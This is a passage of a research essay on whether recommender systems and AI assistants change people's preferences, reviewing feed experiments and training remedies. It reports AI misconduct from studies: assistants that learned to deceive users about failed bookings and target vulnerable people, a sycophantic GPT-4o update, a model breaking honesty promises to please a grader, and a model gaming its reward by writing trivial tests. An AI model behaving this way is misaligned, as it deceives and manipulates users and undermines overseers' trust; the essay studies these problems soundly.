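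After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the trend in American politics. People were also angrier and sadder while reading the more hostile feed, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on their emotions.

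*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It tested five rankings that promoted things like reliable news or posts that both Democrats and Republicans would find valuable. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news, well-being or support for political violence.

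Six months of this treatment therefore produced no larger shift than one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough, because the rankings differed and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. But it gives no sign that such effects keep growing.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. After each video, some people got three recommendations from the same side and one from the other, while the rest got two of each. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but hardly changed their opinions. A separate test of increasingly extreme videos had similarly weak effects. The researchers stress that they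 can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none detected when switched off |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 1,256 | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 degrees cooler toward the other party |
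| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | 9,386 | 6 months | 0.03 standard deviations less hostility between parties |
| Liu and colleagues, copy of YouTube | 8,883 | 15 to 30 minutes | Little or none |

People's factual beliefs have also proved fairly stable. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) tracked volunteers' devices during the 2020 election and the pandemic. Those who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram were no worse at telling true claims from false ones. But the volunteers chose how much to use these platforms, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

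The results support the claim that feeds can change people, at least on X, but the average changes are small. They are evidence against the idea that feeds are rapidly changing most of their users. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations could still matter in a close election, and a few people may have changed much more than the average.

### Whether the changes paid

A platform gains from changing its users only if the changed users are worth more to it. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement when they added hostile posts or when they moved them down the feed, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, rankings that reduced hostility lowered the time people spent per day by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X.

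X's own algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to it. But the posts it chose had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so people may simply have found them more entertaining. The causal test that Everitt and colleagues proposed requires posts to affect opinions and those opinions to affect clicks. These experiments support the first effect, but none of them isolated the second.

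*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled laboratory experiment that is more relevant to the question because it varied what the ranking rewarded. Personalization and a reward for engagement together led people to consume more ideologically extreme content. Their consumption could have changed without their beliefs changing.

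### Whether people became easier to predict

The feed experiments measured opinions and clicks, but none tested how well anyone could forecast an individual. A rough calculation from Gauthier and colleagues' figures shows that the algorithm made a randomly chosen user's view of Zelensky harder to predict, because it divided opinion more evenly. An observer who guessed that every user viewed him positively would have been wrong 33.4 percent of the time without the algorithm and 40.9 percent with it. The entropy of the answer would have risen from 0.92 bits to 0.98.

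The shift seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. So although the group's opinions as a whole became harder to predict, each person's opinions may have become easier to predict for an observer who knew their party.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) offers some evidence that algorithms concentrate people's attention. It models what users would do without algorithmic curation, and finds that they would engage less on average but spread their engagement more evenly over accounts they already follow. Suppose a woman follows four accounts. If she engages with each equally often, the entropy of which account she engages with next is 2 bits. If the feed concentrates 70 percent of her engagement on one account and leaves 10 percent for each of the others, the entropy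 is 1.36 bits. The lower entropy would make her easier to predict on the platform, but what the feed shows her could explain the whole change, and her interests might be as broad as before.

### A bedtime reminder that retrained a recommender

The most informative experiment on how a recommender and its users affect each other began as a public health campaign. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record short messages telling viewers to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 users whose feeds favored these messages between one and five in the morning with 100,000 whose feeds did not. The boost lasted a week, but stopped for each user after one reminder.

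The campaign backfired. Users in the first group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app late at night that week and 2.18 percent more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher than the other group's.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders gave the recommender new evidence about what some users liked. It had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. When they watched the reminders, the recommender changed what it offered. Over the next eight weeks, video games, anime and sports took up a larger share of their feeds, while books and cars took up a smaller one. The changes were greatest in categories that had previously gone together with celebrity videos. Live broadcasts, which this recommender didn't select, gained no viewers.

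This is good evidence that a small, temporary change can have effects that last for weeks because the system learns from it. It doesn't show that the recommender learned to change people's tastes. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender mostly discovered tastes people already had, and that kind of improvement could make steering unnecessary.

Users also became more likely to watch the videos the recommender offered, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recommender choosing better videos within each category. But users might also have changed, for instance by getting used to watching videos late at night. The platform's records aren't enough to fully separate the effect of better recommendations from the effect of users becoming easier to please.

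Being easier to please would not have made users more predictable either. The platform shows its average user 400 videos a day, and she watches about 120 of them, or 30 percent, so the entropy of each response is about 0.88 bits. If that share rose to 31 percent, the entropy would rise slightly, to 0.89 bits, making her responses slightly harder to predict.

### Platforms that plan ahead

None of these experiments varied how far into the future a recommender's rewards extended, although Russell's argument depends on it. Some platforms train systems to count later rewards. *Horizon* (2018), a paper by Facebook engineers, describes a reinforcement learning system that decided whether to send people certain notifications. Its reward rose with their activity on Facebook and fell with each notification sent, and it estimated the long-term value of sending a notification or holding it back. In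 2019, Google researchers reported testing reinforcement learning on live YouTube traffic, including a recommender called SlateQ that estimated the long-term engagement each recommendation would lead to.

The companies judged these systems mainly by engagement, which can rise for several reasons. A notification system may learn that someone likes to hear from her sister and ignores everything else. It may also learn that three weeks of notifications at breakfast will give her the habit of opening the app then. Either would raise engagement and so count as success. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which recommenders that got more clicks also tended to shift users' preferences more, but engagement figures from a real platform can't show whether a system is meeting users' existing preferences or changing them.

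### Assistants trained on their users' approval

An AI assistant can influence people more directly than a feed can, because it writes the words they read. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what an assistant would learn if its reward were a thumbs up or thumbs down from users. The experiment started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and training made it more likely to give the kinds of replies those users liked.

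Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. When users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage them. It learned to respond to failed flight bookings by saying that they had succeeded, or by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

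In these examples the assistant mostly gained by telling people what they wanted to hear. The last setting is closer to Russell's worry. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoke for the first time, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It had learned to influence their decision because the result raised its later score. But Williams and colleagues had built these higher ratings into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic.

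The researchers also made most users harder to exploit. In one version, only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the assistant learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training can favor this because it earns more approval overall. Suppose sensible advice gets a thumbs up from 90 percent of ordinary users and 20 percent of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets a thumbs up from 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of vulnerable ones. An assistant that encourages only the vulnerable users then gets a thumbs up from 90 percent of both groups, which is more than it would get by giving everyone sensible advice.

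| What the assistant does | Thumbs up per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 88.6 |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6 |
| Encourages only the 2 vulnerable users | 90.0 |

Targeting adds only 1.4 points, so a company that tracked average approval would barely notice it. A researcher who tested the assistant on a few dozen ordinary users would probably see nothing wrong. The averages in the feed experiments could also hide large effects on 2 percent of people.

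The assistant's task was easier than it would be with real users, because each simulated user's background description hinted at whether the person was gullible or independent. Real people don't say this outright, though they may reveal a good deal over months of conversation.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the assistant's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led the assistant to learn subtler manipulation.

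### The flattering version of ChatGPT

A milder case followed a few months later in a very widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

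In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the feedback included users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it.

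The episode is strong evidence that rewarding approval can change how a widely used assistant behaves, but weak evidence about changes in people. OpenAI described what the model did but reported no measure of whether users became angrier or more impulsive. The company also blamed short-term feedback, so the model could have learned to flatter without being rewarded for any lasting change in users. The favorable trial may have mattered as much as the training, since a company that keeps the version users like best can end up selecting for flattery.

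### What assistants do to real people

Experiments show that conversations with AI can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to each person had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a developer who rewarded persuasion alone could produce a model that misinforms people.

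*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

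This supplies part of what the feed experiments lacked, because the same replies that changed people also got better ratings. It doesn't prove that the change caused the better ratings. Someone may like hearing that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, whether or not it hardens her attitude toward her.

The same pattern appears in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases where it might distort a person's beliefs, replace their judgment about what matters or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate conversations higher when they had more of this potential for harm, so a developer who trained on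 those ratings would reward it. The researchers could see only the conversations, not what people did afterwards.

### Pleasing a grader and changing one

Developers also train models with automated graders, programs that score the model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this teaches a model to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both usually lead to the same behavior, because graders usually reward what developers want.

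To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

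| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed about the grader. In a set of 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader more often, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed relatively little. Reinforcement learning apparently made this model more responsive to whatever was scoring it. This makes the first half of Russell's argument more credible for language models, since a system can come to pursue the judgment that determines its reward.

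The second half requires the system to change that judgment. A waiter who learns that a customer tips well for strong coffee, and so brings it to her, is following her preference. He changes her preference only if he gets her used to strong coffee because that will make her tip better next month. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the model couldn't change what the grader would reward later, so it could only work out the grader's preferences and follow them. Højmark and colleagues mention that a model might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the reward process, but their experiment doesn't test for this.

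The difference matters less when the grader is a person. An assistant that tries to please the same user every day will affect what she expects and enjoys, whether or not it gains from doing so. If training then rewards the assistant for her approval over months, it could gradually shift from pleasing her to changing her preferences.

### The missing test

An experiment could test most of the chain by randomly giving people either a myopic recommender or one that counts rewards over months. The two would choose from the same posts and differ only in how far ahead they counted rewards. Each would have to learn only from its own group's data. Luo and colleagues warn that when a platform pools its data, what it learns from one group can affect the other group's recommendations and make the difference between the groups look smaller.

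After six months or so, everyone would spend two weeks with the same neutral selection of posts. This step is essential because a narrow feed makes anyone look predictable. An independent model, with the same amount of data about each person, would then forecast their choices. The researchers could score it by its average surprise:

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of choices and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what the person actually did. A forecaster that always gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent scores 1 bit, and one that always gives it 80 percent scores 0.32 bits. If the forecaster scored lower on the long-horizon group than on the others, and the groups had started out equal, then the longer horizon had made people more predictable. A second forecaster that wasn't given people's identities could show whether they had also become more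 alike. The researchers would also have to follow people who quit the platform, since a group can become more predictable by losing its least predictable members.

A lower score wouldn't show that the recommender had gained from the change. To find out, the researchers could swap the recommenders for half of each group and give both recommenders the same records. If people from the long-horizon group still clicked more than people from the other group when the myopic recommender chose their posts, the gain would come from the change in the people. If they clicked only as much as the other group, it would come from what the long-horizon recommender knew or how it chose posts.

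The experiment would need many people if the effects were as small as those on political attitudes. A simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and about 17,400 for a difference of 0.03. Large platforms could easily run an experiment of that size. The Chinese video platform assigned a tenth of its registered users to the group whose feeds favored the sleep reminders, though most of them never received one.

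None of the experiments in this section made this comparison. Luo and colleagues came closest, with random assignment, a recommender that kept learning, and eight weeks of records afterwards. But both of their groups had the same kind of recommender, and they did not use an outside model to forecast what people would do. Companies have little reason to run the full test. Zhu and colleagues note that intrusive tests on a live platform can hurt its business, which is why researchers so often use simulations. A company that found its users had become more predictable might also have to explain the change to them.

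Getting consent would also be difficult, because people behave differently when they know how a recommender learns from them, as Cen and colleagues found with their music player. The researchers would have to tell people that their feed might be designed to influence them over several months, without telling them which feed they had.

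## Whether a system can be trained to leave people's preferences alone

Suppose a company ran this experiment and found that its recommender had made people more predictable. It might then train a new version that loses points whenever a user's tastes change. But people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and the new version would score better if it also prevented those changes.

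A listener might play pop 80 percent of the time and folk the rest. Without a recommendation app, she would play them equally within a year because her new friends play folk music. An app penalized for any change in her preferences would score better by recommending plenty of pop and making folk hard to find. If this worked, the entropy of her next choice would stay at 0.72 bits instead of rising to 1 bit. The penalty, meant to protect her from influence, would have made her more predictable than she would have been without the app.

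Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that neither steer people nor hold them in place.

### Training without credit for later effects

The simplest remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it considers only the next reward. Suppose an assistant picks one book a week for Ruth, a student on a ten-week literature course, and she rates each book. At first she gives thrillers 6 and difficult novels 2. After three difficult novels her taste changes permanently, and she gives difficult novels 9 and thrillers 3. Over n weeks, her ratings total 6n if the assistant picks only thrillers and 6 + 9(n − 3) if it picks only difficult novels. The second total is higher when n is at least 8, so an assistant trained to maximize her total rating over the ten-week course has an incentive to change her taste. A myopic assistant compares only 6 with 2, so it recommends thrillers every week.

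*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for simple cases in which a person can change only once. If a system could get a higher average reward after the change than any policy could get without it, then the system will have an incentive to change her, provided its horizon is long enough.

Myopia removes that incentive, but in Ruth's case it also removes the point of the course. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep some foresight. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will prove later:

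r(MONA) = r(immediate) + r(approval)

If Ruth's teacher thinks a difficult novel deserves 5 extra points for what it will teach her, the novel scores 7 and beats the thriller. The assistant then recommends the novel because the teacher expects it to help. The assistant has no chance to learn during training that difficult novels raise Ruth's later ratings.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on a task in which a language model could make its own later work easier. The model earned points first for writing correct tests for a programming problem, then for writing a program that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, so even a poor program passed. When the researchers trained each step only on its own reward, the model scored lower in training but wrote better programs,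 as measured by tests they had held back. The simple tests resemble users whom a recommender has made easier to satisfy, although here the model changed a test, not a person.

In another task, the benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing some applicants more favorably than others. MONA prevented this when another language model rated the rewritten application, but not when the approval score came from passing the application to a frozen decision-making model and checking how the decision turned out.

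A company would restore the incentive to change users' preferences if it scored recommendations by what those users do months later. Repeated selection among myopic systems can also restore it, as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training.

MONA also can't prevent flattery, because a flattering answer earns approval immediately. And it can keep a system from learning good actions that its overseers don't recognize as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to top players, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, but offer it as preparation for much more capable ones.

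A short horizon can make things worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust in the site. A recommender that counts only immediate clicks always chooses it, while one that also counted later clicks would not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Ignoring gains that pass through changed tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but change which gains count. In their causal diagram of a recommender, the choice of posts affects later clicks by two routes:

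posts → loyalty → clicks

posts → preferences → clicks

They think it is fine for a site to earn loyalty by giving people good recommendations, but not to gain by changing what they like. Their method removes the arrow from posts to preferences when it calculates the score. Preferences still affect clicks in the calculation, but they are the preferences the user would have had if the system had taken some default action. With a for the action, U for the total reward and Z(default) for those preferences, the score is:

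E[U(a, Z(default))]

In the earlier video app example, suppose the default is to show cooking. The political clips then score only the 4 clicks they would get without the change in the viewer's tastes. Cooking scores 6, so the app shows cooking.

This differs from a penalty on change. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent trained on the path-specific score takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person stayed put. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short way. A music app trained like this would have no reason to stop the pop listener from discovering folk, and could start recommending folk once she had.

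The difficulty lies in the counterfactual. Designers have to estimate what a user's preferences would be if the system had behaved differently, and combine them with the effects of what it actually did. Nobody can watch ten political clips and also keep the tastes of someone who didn't watch them. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. They suggest three substitutes:

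- simulate how preferences would develop under a default policy that the designers trust
- assume a rule for how preferences usually develop
- hold preferences at a fixed value, such as the one they have now

They tested all three on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Each slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. Users' interests still drifted, because drift is built into the simulation. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

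So the method protects people only if the side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust, since people already face influences from many directions, but they say this kind of robustness is hard to prove.

### Choosing a baseline

A designer can also penalize a recommender directly for moving people away from some baseline. Carroll and colleagues tested two baselines in a 2022 experiment, people's initial tastes and their "natural" tastes. They called the first "very crude" and warned that nobody wants a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

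The second baseline lets preferences change. The paper's ideal version would show how someone's tastes would develop if she could see everything on offer and had full control over her own development. Nobody can observe that, so the paper settles for random recommendations, which at least prevent the recommender from choosing what she sees.

Random selection isn't neutral, however. If 70 percent of a site's videos are about football, a random feed is mostly football, and the "natural" user may drift toward it. Random content can also polarize people. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes a result by Hązła and colleagues for people whose preferences move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. If they all see the same randomly chosen content for long enough, they almost surely split into two opposite camps. A recommender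 penalized for departing from that baseline could therefore score worse if it prevented the split.

The baseline also counts good influence as harm. Ruth might never come to enjoy difficult novels if she picked books at random, so the penalty would be largest if the course succeeded.

### Keeping tastes where they started

Dean and Morgenstern study the strictest version of the goal, in which a recommender tries to keep preferences stationary. They represent a user's taste as an arrow p of length 1 and each item as an arrow q of the same length. How much she likes an item is p·q, which is positive when the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees. After each item, her taste points in the direction of:

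p + η(p·q)q

The number η measures how impressionable she is. Her taste moves toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes. Each time she gets the same item, the tangent of the angle between her taste and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η. If η is 0.5 and she starts 60 degrees from an item, which means she likes it only moderately, she is 49 degrees away after one recommendation and less than 2 degrees away after ten.

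Pleasing users is therefore very easy in this model. A recommender can pick any item a user likes slightly and repeat it until she loves it. If it gives each user the item closest to their current taste and there are fewer items than users, groups of users end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

To keep a user's taste from changing, the recommender is instead scored by how closely her current taste matches her initial one. Repeatedly showing her the nearest item scores badly because her taste drifts toward it. A random mix can do better. If one item lies 30 degrees to each side of her taste, showing each half the time tends to keep her taste in the middle. This fails when the items are 60 degrees to each side, because at that distance an item pulls harder as her taste gets closer to it, so a chance move toward one item tends to grow. The limit in this two-item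 case is 45 degrees, so the recommender's catalog needs enough items near her taste.

The proof also assumes that people become less impressionable over time, because otherwise each new item would keep shifting their preferences. The recommender also has to know a user's initial taste, which it can learn only from her reactions to items that are already changing that taste. Dean and Morgenstern show when this is possible in principle, but leave it to later work to develop a method that handles noisy reactions.

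In their model, nobody's preferences change without recommendations, so keeping someone's preferences fixed is the same as not influencing them. The goal is harmless when people would change little on their own, for example over a few days or in matters where their tastes have been roughly settled for years. But to keep the pop listener's taste fixed, the app would have to counteract her friends' influence.

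Tastes can stay fixed without being narrow. The random mix offers more variety than a single repeated item, and a recommender that keeps a million people's tastes where they started also preserves the differences among them. But the method can also change tastes, because Dean and Morgenstern designed it to bring a user's taste to any target that the catalog can balance, and her initial taste is only one possible target.

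### Which of a person's selves should count

Choosing a target or a baseline means giving some version of a person authority over the others. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this. Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function. Theirs depends on the person's current state of mind, θ, and the system's action can change θ as well as the outside world:

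reward = R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

Ruth can then give the same novel 2 points in September and 9 in November, and the best plan depends on which rating counts. Suppose that without the assistant she would read only thrillers and her taste would stay the same.

| Whose ratings count | Ten thrillers | Ten difficult novels | What the assistant recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's at the time of each book | 60 | 69 | Difficult novels |
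| Ruth's at the end, applied to every book | 60 | 90 | Difficult novels |
| Ruth's at the start, applied to every book | 60 | 20 | Thrillers |
| Those she would have given without the assistant | 60 | 20 | Thrillers |
| Ruth's this week only | 6 | 2 | Thrillers |

Carroll and colleagues consider three more rules. One forbids the system from changing how preferences would naturally develop, so Ruth gets thrillers. Another lets the designer decide in advance which version of her is right. The last allows a plan only if every version of her would do at least as well as without the system. Difficult novels fail this test because they leave the original Ruth 40 points worse off.

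Someone who thinks a literature course should be able to change its students will prefer the rules that recommend difficult novels. But if the novels were conspiracy videos, which Ruth dislikes until she has watched three and loves from then on, those rules would turn her into a conspiracy theorist, and the cautious rules would prevent this. All the numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only these ratings can recommend the novels and reject the videos. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, who would rate his first conspiracy video at −100 and each later one at 100. They note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

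Relying on a person's initial preferences has other problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he likes, it will keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Asking him again later may not help, because he will still believe and will repeat that he wants the videos. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every day of it at −10.

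A system judged by people's final preferences has the most freedom, because it can do anything they will approve of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers, resembles this rule, and that this may help explain why the models flatter people.

The rule that protects every version of a person is the safest, but doing nothing always satisfies it and is often the only plan that does. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They conclude that all eight rules either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They are not entirely pessimistic, because people usually help each other in acceptable ways without settling which version of a person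 should count.

### Asking people how they want to change

Ruth's ratings don't show an important difference between the novels and the videos. She signed up for a literature course, presumably hoping to enjoy harder books, but she never asked to become a conspiracy theorist. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender needs to know about meta-preferences such as Ruth's, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, one of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and many people enjoy films they wish they didn't. People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be glad of a taste she acquired through study but resent the same taste if a company deliberately gave it to her.

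Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and get her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show her what it has inferred about her, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her correct it. A rule that allowed only the changes Ruth had asked for would permit the novels and exclude the videos.

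They acknowledge that a system could get around this by changing the meta-preferences first. It might recommend that Ruth listen to a series of podcasts about how independent thinkers question official stories. If it then asked whether she would like to see some alternative views, she would sincerely say yes.

Her answer would also depend on how the system asked. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained people, reworded questions or displayed extra information to make people's stated preferences fit the form a learning algorithm assumes.

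*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a survey in which 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. A tutor and a news assistant might therefore need different permissions from the same person.

Kanwal and Tran propose combining several limits. A system could change a person's preferences and beliefs only so much, could not set her short-term wants too strongly against her long-term values, and would have to avoid outcomes she later regretted. The limit on regret is weak on its own, because a converted Bob has no regrets. The limit on conflict might catch his case if he still valued accuracy, but someone would have to measure that conflict and decide how much to allow. The proposal is theoretical, so its effect on real people is unknown.

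Detailed knowledge of what people want can also help a system exploit them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos a day and is rewarded if the user watches it to the end. She is more likely to finish a video if it suits her preferences or if its tricks, such as cliffhangers, exploit her weaknesses. A recommender that knew both her preferences and her weaknesses got her to finish about 77 percent of its videos, but left her about 2.4 points a day worse off than if she had done something else. One that chose the video she would most enjoy got her to finish about 46 percent, and left her about 3 points a day better off.

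A recommender that initially knew only the simulated user's preferences did less harm at first, but it then learned her weaknesses from what she watched, and its choices became worse for her. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn what people value than to learn where they are irrational, but in their simulation the goal of getting videos watched eventually led the recommender to learn both. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favors personalization, also warns that a system that knows a user well might gradually move her preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve her wishes.

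### What the rules require

Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly prohibited certain methods of changing people instead of saying how people ought to change. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

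A chatbot that tricked people into giving up their medicine could meet all these conditions. An app that slowly narrowed someone's taste in music almost certainly would not, because it would be hard to point to any deception or significant harm. To apply the condition about what a person would otherwise have decided, regulators also have to estimate how that person would have behaved if the system had acted differently, as designers of path-specific objectives do.

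Companies' own rules are broader. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how each company wants its models to behave, both tell models to respect users' autonomy and not to manipulate them. Anthropic's constitution treats it as a warning sign if a model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone. That test works better for a single conversation than for a slow change over months, in which each message might be honest and harmless by itself.

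Other training rewards can also outweigh a written rule. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.
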